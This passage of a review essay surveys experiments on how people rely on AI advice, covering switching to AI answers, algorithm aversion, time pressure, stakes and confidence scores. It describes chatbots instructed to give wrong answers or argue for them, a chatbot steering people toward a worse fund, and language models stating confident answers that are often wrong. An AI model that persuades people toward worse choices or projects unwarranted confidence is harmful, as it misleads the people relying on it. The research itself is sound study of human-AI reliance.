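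Wrong advice is especially informative when there are many possible answers. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of getting a picture right unaided, and the AI wrongly labels it a truck. If the person's mistakes are spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories, they would say "truck" unprompted only 0.4 / 15 = 2.7% of the time. If people like this say "truck" 22% of the time when they see the advice, the switching rate *s* follows from

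0.027 + 0.973 × *s* = 0.22

so *s* is about 0.2. In a yes-or-no task, the same person would make the AI's mistake unprompted 40% of the time, and a switching rate of 0.2 would raise that only to 52%. The influence of the AI would be much harder to separate from ordinary error.

According to the model, people switched most often when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they switched more often with more accurate versions of the AI. To check this, Tejeda and colleagues gave the task to another 75 people in an answer-first design, which let the researchers observe switches directly, and found the same pattern. This is good evidence for the method, at least in a simple task where people learned the correct answer after every picture.

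Tejeda and colleagues also report that people's switching was more effective than 87% to 97% of randomly generated strategies, depending on the version of the AI. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of those strategies would have been absurd, such as following the AI only when it was unsure.

### Preferred advisers and influential ones

People's stated preference for human advisers poorly predicts whose advice changes their decisions. In investment experiments at City St George's, University of London, people preferred human advisers, but AI advice influenced them about as much. Ракурс's *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые*, a news report on the research, explains that the perceived usefulness of the advice outweighed people's dislike of AI. Musso and Kappes (2023) appear to describe an earlier stage of this work, with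 two experiments of 138 and 578 people. Participants said which kind of adviser they preferred, then played an investment game for money over 32 or 26 rounds with advice from a human or an AI.

Someone can prefer human advice and still use an AI's without contradiction. The preference shows which adviser they would choose if they had both. When they have only the AI's advice, they have to decide whether it is better than no advice, and even someone who dislikes AI may think it is.

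An AI can also be more persuasive than a human. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30. Human advisers paid to persuade had significantly less influence. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice made no measurable difference.

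Human involvement can still make advice more appealing. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a savings bank, attributes much of the benefit of human involvement in AI-based advice to the warmer impression it makes on customers. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts found that 384 people making investment decisions gave more weight to advice labelled as human than to advice labelled as AI, but only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned.

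These studies measure different things. Roberts changed only the label, whereas Greubel and colleagues compared chatbots with real people, who may have argued less well or written less. A chatbot could be more persuasive in conversation even if labeling a message as a chatbot's didn't make it more persuasive.

### When an employer can see the switches

People may also reject advice they believe is right because they worry that following it would look bad. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through the online labour market Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each initial answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could keep their answer or switch. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time. A human-resources specialist would then rate them, and the ratings affected who got a second job at double the pay.

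The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to judge how accurate they would be at the same task with the same kind of help.

| | Switches hidden | Switches visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
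| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who reached the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switches were visible spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to switch. Almog simulated workers in the hidden group rejecting a random 14% of the recommendations they had accepted, and their gains from the AI fell to almost exactly the level of the visible group.

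Almog explains the behaviour with a rule. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own answer. If they expect the evaluator to penalise switching, they should subtract the penalty from that threshold. When 135 workers returned for the second job, those whose switches had been visible rated other workers, and their pay depended partly on the accuracy of the partner they chose. They penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. A worker who expected that penalty, about a third of a wrong answer per switch, would switch only when less than about 52% sure.

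The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. When they could choose one quality for their public feedback to emphasise, 25.8% of those who expected it to mention their use of AI chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the hidden group. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track record made no difference.

The design makes switching especially embarrassing, though, because every switch shows that the worker first gave a different answer. Workers may have been hiding their mistakes as much as their use of AI. If they had seen the recommendation from the start, nobody could have counted how often they changed their answers.

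Image concerns explain only part of the under-reliance. Workers would have scored about 85% if they had copied the AI every time. Those whose switches were hidden scored 5.9 points below that, and making switches visible lowered scores by another 2.7 points.

### Aversion or appreciation?

Researchers disagree about whether people are biased against algorithms. *Algorithm aversion* means relying less on an algorithm than on a human, even when the algorithm is at least as good, and *algorithm appreciation* means the opposite. In their review, Fu and Hanaki trace aversion to work by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015 and appreciation to Logg and colleagues in 2019. They also cite a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues that found stronger aversion in tasks people consider subjective, which is consistent with the sarcasm result.

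Fu and Hanaki's own experiment shows how much the result depends on which humans the AI is compared with. In 2023 and 2024, 87 students received advice from either GPT-4 or another student. In 2025, 133 more received advice from GPT-4, linguistics experts or students from the earlier sessions.

| Adviser | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023–24 | 0.59 |
| Students in the same session, 2023–24 | 0.33 |
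| GPT-4, 2025 | 0.51 |
| Students from earlier sessions, 2025 | 0.32 |
| Linguistics experts, 2025 | 0.55 |

People seem to favor the AI's advice over fellow students' advice, but slightly favor experts' advice over the AI's in the same year. This may be because they follow whoever they expect to be better at the task, which is a simpler explanation than appreciation of AI in one case and aversion to it in the other. Their expectations can also change, and Fu and Hanaki suggest this may be why people gave GPT-4 less weight in the second set of sessions than in the first.

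Those expectations weren't very accurate. GPT-4's estimates were off by 27.9 percentage points on average and the students' by 28.1, so its advice deserved only slightly more weight than theirs. In 2025, students gave the most weight to the experts' advice, which was the least accurate. Their estimates were off by 30.8 points on average, though the experts had no financial incentive to be accurate.

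A rough calculation shows how much weight the advice deserved. If two people's errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

Before seeing advice, students in the first GPT-4 group were off by 29.7 points on average, which gives a best weight on the advice of about 0.53. Students in the group with student advisers were off by 28.7 points, which gives about 0.51. By this standard, students gave GPT-4's advice slightly too much weight and other students' advice far too little. If the same features of an article misled both adviser and student, the calculation would overstate the value of combining their answers.

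A low weight on AI advice doesn't by itself show aversion to AI, because people often give other people's advice too little weight as well. To show aversion, an experiment must compare AI advice with human advice of similar quality. People can also reject an AI's advice for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it, as Almog's workers did. Those whose switches were visible had the same information about the AI as the others, including its 85% accuracy, so better evidence that it works would probably not have been enough to change their behaviour.

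## What do time limits and money at stake change?

Almog's freelancers passed up good advice because an employer could see them taking it. A deadline or a penalty for mistakes might also change how people use an AI, but the direction isn't obvious. Someone short of time may copy the AI's answer to save effort, or may not stop to read it. If money is at stake, people may check the advice more carefully or prefer it to their own guess.

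### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the effects of time limits and money at stake in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

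People with access to the AI had a chat window running GPT-4o beside each puzzle, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on a random subset of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way.

In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, about a third of them without the chatbot. Those without it got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident overall than those without it (77.0% against 65.3%), and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

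Study 2 added a 30-second limit for half of its participants, and Study 3 added pay and feedback.

| Study and condition | Accuracy without the chatbot | Accuracy with access to it | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | about 51% | 92.7% | 20.2% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 25.4% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% | 67.4% | 27.7% |
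| 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 87.6% | 20.0% |
| 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 92.2% | 42.3% |

The last two columns cover only puzzles where people opened the chat. In Studies 2 and 3, accuracy without the chatbot comes from one puzzle per person, so it is less precise than the other figures.

### Surrender or reasonable deference?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, where a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, where a person hands part of a problem to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. The distinction is part of a broader theory that adds AI, as "System 3", to fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2).

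The definition is about how people think, but the experiments measured only their answers. In cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73.2%) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

These labels don't fit the definitions very well. Someone who works through the chatbot's explanation but misses the flaw counts as having surrendered, while someone who copies a correct answer without reading the explanation isn't counted, because the analysis covers only wrong advice. "Offloading" is also an odd name for rejecting the tool's answer and solving the puzzle alone.

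Many of the people who followed wrong answers would have made a mistake anyway. Suppose the people who opened the chat would have done as well without it as the group that had no access. They would then have solved about 46 of every 100 puzzles on which they consulted a wrong chatbot. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% implies that they solved about 19. So of the 80 wrong answers they followed, about 27 replaced what would have been a correct answer. In the other 53 cases, they would probably have been wrong without the chatbot, often making the same mistake, since the chatbot gave the answer that tempts most people.

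Following the chatbot was also a fairly good policy. It had been set up to fail on half of the puzzles, but people alone were right slightly less often than it was, so access to it raised average accuracy in Study 1 by about five points. The participants didn't know about the setup, and anyone who had used ChatGPT before probably expected the chatbot to be right much more than half the time. If that expectation was reasonable, deferring to the chatbot was also reasonable by Fok and Weld's strategy standard.

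There is still some evidence that people checked too little. Wrong answers to this kind of puzzle are often easy to catch, for example by adding up the prices of the bat and the ball. Across the three studies, people who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answers and solve the puzzle. People who trusted AI more were much less likely to do so. But people without the chatbot also gave the wrong answer more than half the time, presumably because many didn't check their own first thought either. Access to a wrong answer from the chatbot made errors more common, but this doesn't show that people stop thinking when they use an AI, or that those who deferred had no good reason to.

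To distinguish surrender from reasonable deference, a study would need participants to answer on their own before seeing the chatbot's advice. Participants would also need to know how accurate the chatbot was, because otherwise following it too often would not clearly be a mistake.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

The time limit in Study 2 made people worse at the puzzles, but it didn't clearly make them less selective about advice. Among the 485 participants, accuracy fell by 14 points on the puzzle without the chatbot and 13 points on the others. People opened the chat slightly less often with the limit than without it (on 49.9% of puzzles versus 53.9%). They followed about as many of its wrong answers (72.3% versus 74.6%) but fewer of its correct ones (67.4% versus 80.3%). The difference between these two changes was not statistically significant.

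People followed correct answers less often, but this may not mean they had become more sceptical. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, so someone who opened the chat and read the right answer but didn't type it in time may appear to have rejected it.

In a later analysis that pooled the three studies, people followed wrong advice (surrender) about as often with a time limit as without one, in about 80% and 76% of cases. (Study 2 gives 72.3% for what seem to be the same cases as the 80%, perhaps because the two analyses treated unanswered puzzles differently.) The pooled analysis also found that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (an odds ratio of 3.19, only just significant). This appears to contradict those similar rates, but the odds compare surrender with offloading, where people rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle, and most of the change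 was in offloading. Its share fell from about 18% to 6% under the limit, while the share of cases in which people rejected a wrong answer and still got the puzzle wrong rose from about 6% to 14%, as they had less time to find the right answer.

In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all participants, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and with a correct one. Correct advice helped a great deal with or without the limit, but it didn't reduce the loss from time pressure. Shaw and Nave also argue that a correct chatbot protects people from the effects of time pressure. Among people who used it at least twice, accuracy with correct advice fell by about 9 points under the limit, from 80.0% to 71.3%, compared with about 17 points among people who used it once or not at all. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed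 in other ways.

### Faster work and more over-reliance

A time limit may matter more when people see the advice without having to ask for it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of logical rules, such as "migraine and thirst and low blood pressure → tranquilizers". Some conditions in the rules, such as low blood pressure here, were not on the list, so people had to work them out from other rules first. The best medicine scored 1 point, an acceptable but inferior one half a point, and a wrong one nothing.

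The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also named the intermediate condition behind each recommendation. One group of participants had no AI, one saw its advice with the question (a concurrent design), one saw the advice after giving an initial answer, and a fourth got a random mixture of the three.

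Two clocks put people under time pressure. One counted down the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien and turned red at zero. People could take longer without penalty, but they then had time to treat fewer aliens in the session.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute sessions with and without the clocks. Over-reliance on advice shown with the question was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. The design may have hidden an effect, because after a session with the clocks, people kept up the faster pace in sessions without them. The second experiment therefore gave each of its 316 participants a single 20-minute session, with or without the clocks.

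| Assistance | Score, no clocks → clocks | Seconds per alien, no clocks → clocks | Over-reliance, no clocks → clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice with the question | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after an initial answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

This time, over-reliance rose significantly when people saw the advice together with the question. The over-reliance rate is based on the traditional view, so it includes mistakes people would have made without the advice. It also counts a poisonous choice and a second-best one as equal errors.

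The 18-point rise in over-reliance reduced accuracy only slightly. The AI gave imperfect advice on only 40% of the aliens, so the rise affected about 7 answers in 100, and some of those still earned half a point. Meanwhile, people worked almost twice as fast. At these average speeds, a person who sees the advice with the question treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores about 21.7 points, compared with about 22 aliens and 16.6 points for a person who answers before seeing the advice.

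So the condition with the most over-reliance also produced the most correct prescriptions. People using the faster method earn about 5 more points in the session but also lose about 2.4 more through wrong or inferior prescriptions. Answering first is better, despite being slower, if a lost point does more than about twice as much harm as an earned point does good. An emergency department would also have to count the harm to patients who wait.

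The effect of a deadline also depends on which stage of the task it applies to. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research by Cao and colleagues, who set separate time limits for the two stages of an answer-first task. Less time to study the question before the initial answer didn't consistently make people rely on the AI more, and less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually made them rely on it less. In the alien task, people who answered first had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. If they were running behind, keeping their first answer was quickest, whereas people who saw the advice from the start could save time by accepting it.

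### Do some people over-rely more than others?

Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how much they over-relied on the AI. People mostly stayed in the same group from the first half of the session to the second, with or without time pressure. The group that over-relied less scored significantly higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. The group that over-relied more generally didn't beat the AI.

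Part of this is true by definition, because anyone who rejects more bad advice has more chances to choose a better medicine. Swaroop and colleagues therefore also sorted people using data from the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second half. The result was almost the same, which suggests a real and fairly stable difference between people.

Swaroop and colleagues describe the difference as a possible trait, but it could simply be skill at logic puzzles. A person who quickly finds the best medicine will disagree with the AI whenever it recommends another one, however much they trust the AI. Personality questionnaires and a measure of how much people enjoy thinking didn't significantly predict who would over-rely. People who over-relied more also answered faster, but the reported correlations, −0.04 and −0.02, are far too small to be significant in groups of this size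 and may be regression slopes instead.

The two groups seemed to benefit from different kinds of help. Among participants who got the mixture and worked against the clocks, those who over-relied more on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when its advice came with the question and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice immediately. A system could track how each person responds to its early mistakes and ask only those who tend to accept them to answer first. Swaroop and colleagues didn't test such a system, and the groups in this comparison were small. Such a system would also work only where it soon gets feedback on which of its answers were wrong.

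### Pathologists and fake reviews

Experts may also rely more on an AI when they are short of time, without switching from correct to wrong answers more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one.

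The time limit didn't make this happen more often, but under it the pathologists gave more weight to the AI's figure, and when they were misled, their estimates ended up further from the truth. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The estimates were made two weeks apart, and people rarely give the same percentage twice, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI.

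*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared time pressure with financial pressure. Its 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, using Schemmer and colleagues' answer-first procedure, and the AI was again wrong on half of them. A correct answer earned 50 cents. In one condition, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In another, a correct answer earned the 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds.

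Under the time limit, people took 20 seconds on average instead of 30, rushing more than they needed to, and their accuracy fell. Among those who saw explanations, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also fell, meaning that they used less of the correct advice and gave up more of their own correct answers. These averages fit better with people becoming worse at telling good advice from bad than with Haduong and Smith's explanation, which is that people relied more on the AI. Heavier reliance should have led people to use more of the correct advice, although one participant did admit to just going along with the AI when the timer was on. It is still uncertain that people became worse at judging advice, because in the statistical models pressure predicted accuracy but neither reliance rate.

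The threat of losing money made people slower but not more accurate. They spent 40% longer on their initial answers and 10% longer considering the advice. The extra effort probably couldn't help much, because people can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones (earlier participants got about 55% right, close to chance). The penalty also gave them no reason to change how they chose, since someone who must pick one of two answers should pick the likelier one whether a mistake costs nothing or 80 cents.

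### Paying people and telling them the answers

Money combined with feedback had a much larger effect on the reasoning puzzles, where careful thought does help. In Shaw and Nave's third study, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. A general warning to be careful did not produce this improvement in Peters and Scharlau's experiment.

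Their unaided accuracy also improved, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy by at least as much as before. People given wrong advice scored 30.7% without pay and feedback, about 12 points below their unaided score, and 45.5% with pay and feedback, about 19 points below. Over right and wrong advice together, access to the chatbot no longer raised accuracy. These participants were better at the puzzles than the chatbot, which was right half the time, and should have relied on it less than they did.

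They had little chance to find that out, however. The chatbot was available on only six puzzles, and someone who opened it on three of them would typically have seen it fail once or twice. That isn't much evidence against a system they may have used successfully for months.

Participants got either both pay and feedback or neither, so the study can't show which made the difference. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback on its own. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant (GPT-4.5 in the first experiment) that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against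 the participant's own answer.

When 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them in the fifth, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. The 61% partly reflects how unsure the students felt about the fifth question, on which Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. Across the wider set of experiments, people needed feedback to tell a consistently helpful assistant from a consistently unhelpful one. Those who got feedback followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%, while people without feedback followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

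So feedback can make people more selective without any change in pay. This also weakens the case for treating surrender as separate from deference. Shaw and Nave reasoned that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, learning about errors should reduce deference, and in both studies it did. Outside the laboratory, someone who takes an AI's advice on a diet or a job application may wait months to find out whether it was good, and even then may not know whether the advice caused the result.

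### When people can say "I don't know"

Stakes have another role when people are free not to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns *G*, a wrong one costs *L* and declining costs nothing. A person whose chance of being right is *p* should answer only if

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, which means *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Under the quiz tournament's scoring for buzzes, the threshold was about 33%, not counting the bonus questions.

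Marcoccia and colleagues tested how AI advice affects this decision. Their five experiments all used the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong, probably because few people write about such details online.

In Study 1a, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The live system failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used wrong answers that the researchers had recorded earlier. Participants without the AI then declined 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%.

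Nothing was at stake in these two studies, so a wild guess carried no greater penalty than an honest "I don't know". In the next three, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Study 2 explained the payments once, at the start, while Study 3 repeated the explanation with every question. Study 4 did too, but it showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

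| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI → AI | Correct answers, no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In Study 2, people also rated their confidence after each question. When no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Being asked for a rating may have encouraged people to guess, since those without the AI declined to answer much less often than in the other studies.

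Money made people a little more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on fewer of the six questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and got more answers right. But the money restored little of their willingness to decline questions. On Study 3's figures, people with money at stake lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it, although they could have broken even by declining every question.

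Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the fall in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that it was nearly always wrong. Someone who thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right should answer, because that is above the 50% threshold, and it would be strange to say "I don't know" after reading an answer from a source they consider fairly good. Most people who look up the colour of a uniform in a film guide would answer too, even if the guide turned out to be wrong. The experiments didn't include a group that got wrong answers from a film guide or another person, so they can't show whether AI stops people admitting ignorance more than other sources do.

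The fall in correct answers is harder to defend. The AI could have lowered the score only by leading people away from answers they would otherwise have got right, and it did so for well over half of those answers. Some of them were probably guesses. The marking scheme accepted "a car" for the vehicle, "a cat" for a character's pet, and green, brown or blue for the colour of a turtle, so people could score reasonably well on common sense alone. With the AI, people replaced many of these vague but acceptable guesses with its specific wrong answers.

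None of these experiments varied the size of the penalty while keeping everything else the same. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered trial designed to do so. The plan is for 400 people to count objects in pictures against the clock, earning 25 cents per correct answer and losing 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents per mistake. By the formula above, answering pays when the chance of being right is above 33%, 50% or 60%. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so following it pays at every level, and any extra reluctance under the highest penalty would have to come from something other than the expected payoff. The trial will also record separately whether people look at the AI's answer and whether they use it. The registry doesn't list any results yet.

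### What engineered errors can show

Researchers often deliberately have an AI give wrong answers, because a good AI may not make enough mistakes to study. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments that did this with nutrition advice, factual questions and mazes.

The method is good at showing how advice changes behaviour. Shaw and Nave chose at random which puzzles came with right answers and which with wrong ones, so the 40-point gap in accuracy between the two groups must come from the advice rather than from the difficulty of the puzzles.

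In Study 1, correct advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. If people always responded this way, access to the chatbot would lower their average accuracy only if it was wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. If it was wrong on 5%, access would raise accuracy by about 23 points. These results can't show how often an AI misleads people in ordinary use, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong about the things people ask, how often they consult it on those questions, and whether they would have answered correctly without it.

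Such a projection is rough, because people might behave differently with an AI that rarely fails. They would have less reason to check its answers, so each mistake could do more damage. Natural errors also tend to occur on different questions from engineered ones. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to give wrong answers to the puzzles, but without such instructions an AI is more likely to fail on obscure or complicated questions, where users may be unable to check the answer.

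Marcoccia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using mistakes the model really made. But they chose questions because the model would fail on them, so it appears to err far more often than it would on a typical set of film questions. The choice of model also matters. In July 2026 they gave the same six questions to three newer systems. Under the study's marking scheme, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less well. A participant who always copied GPT-5.5 would have got five right, while people without AI averaged fewer than two.

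All three systems got the question about the Italian comedy wrong. The character drives a Toyota Aygo, but GPT-5.5 answered that it was a scooter, and Gemini 3.5 Flash that she doesn't drive a car of her own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a different Toyota and cited an online database of cars in films, so a user who wanted to check the answer would have found a source with it.

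## Do confidence scores, explanations and forced reflection help people judge AI advice?

People often follow AI advice only a little more readily when it is right than when it is wrong. Designers have tried to help by showing how confident the AI is, explaining its answers, and making people think before they accept one. Each method can either help people tell right advice from wrong or just make them more or less willing to follow all of it.

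### What makes a confidence score useful

Suppose two AIs each answer a yes-or-no question with 90% confidence, but at that score AI A is right 90% of the time and AI B only 60%. A person who is 70% sure of their own answer should switch if A disagrees with them but not if B does, even though the scores are identical. If the AIs' errors are unrelated, A is right and B wrong in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. A is therefore right in 36 of every 42 disagreements between them, or 86%. Someone who sees only the scores has no basis for choosing between the AIs, and would probably choose B if its score were 95%.

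Developers can fix this by checking B's past answers and displaying 60% where it now displays 90%. But even calibrated scores help people spot mistakes only if they tend to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. An AI that is right 75% of the time and attaches a score of 75% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores can't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, then choose between their own prediction and the AI's. Some workers also saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. These workers switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers without scores switched about equally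 often at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect when workers had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it.

Even so, the scores didn't make the final predictions more accurate. The workers were right 65% of the time alone and the AI 75%, and the AI did better than they did at every level of confidence. The AI was more likely to be wrong when its score was low, but the workers were even more likely to be wrong in those cases. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the AI already. A score can raise accuracy only if, at some levels of confidence, the person is more likely to be right than the AI. The experiment could also have missed a small gain, since each of its eight conditions had only nine people.

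An inaccurate confidence score can improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. This makes sense if they would otherwise have followed its advice too little. The same exaggeration would worsen the decisions of people who already follow it too much.

### Learning what a score means

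People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help them decide. The AI was right half the time in every condition.

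| AI's confidence | Correct in first 10 trials | Correct in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the displayed confidence *c* into the person's own estimate *v* that the AI is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

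Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Someone who accepts every score exactly as stated has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. The average participant started with a *b* of about 0.60 and a *w* of about 0.69, so they treated a score of 50% as 65%, 90% as 89%, and 10% as about 29%. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to how wrong the person's estimate was. With an overconfident AI, for example, *b* should fall.

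Reversed scores were much harder to learn. About 44% of people in that condition were still right on at most 60% of the later trials, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other conditions.

Learning was unusually easy in this setting. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal user would have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and the AI made plenty of mistakes to learn from. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes one mistake in 20 answers, so users need much longer to learn how often it is right when it reports 90% confidence. A quiz team with two AI teammates also has to learn this separately for each one.

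People can disagree about what a confidence score means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

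In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 5,151 US adults each rated a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medication. People shown signs of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. Participants made no decisions, so the study can't show whether the signs of confidence would have changed what they did.

Warren and colleagues suggest explaining where a confidence score comes from. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. People's confidence in their decisions and their self-reported reliance were almost the same in all three groups. They were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they did notice its certainty.

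### Uncertainty in words and highlights

Chatbots can also express doubt in ordinary language, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier language models rarely did, even when they were wrong. When the models were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues also found that the people whose preferences developers use to train these models were biased against hedged text, which may help to explain why the models rarely hedged.

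Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested what happens when an AI hedges. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the web. Most participants also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023. Copilot was right on four of the eight. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in a general form ("It's unclear, but…").

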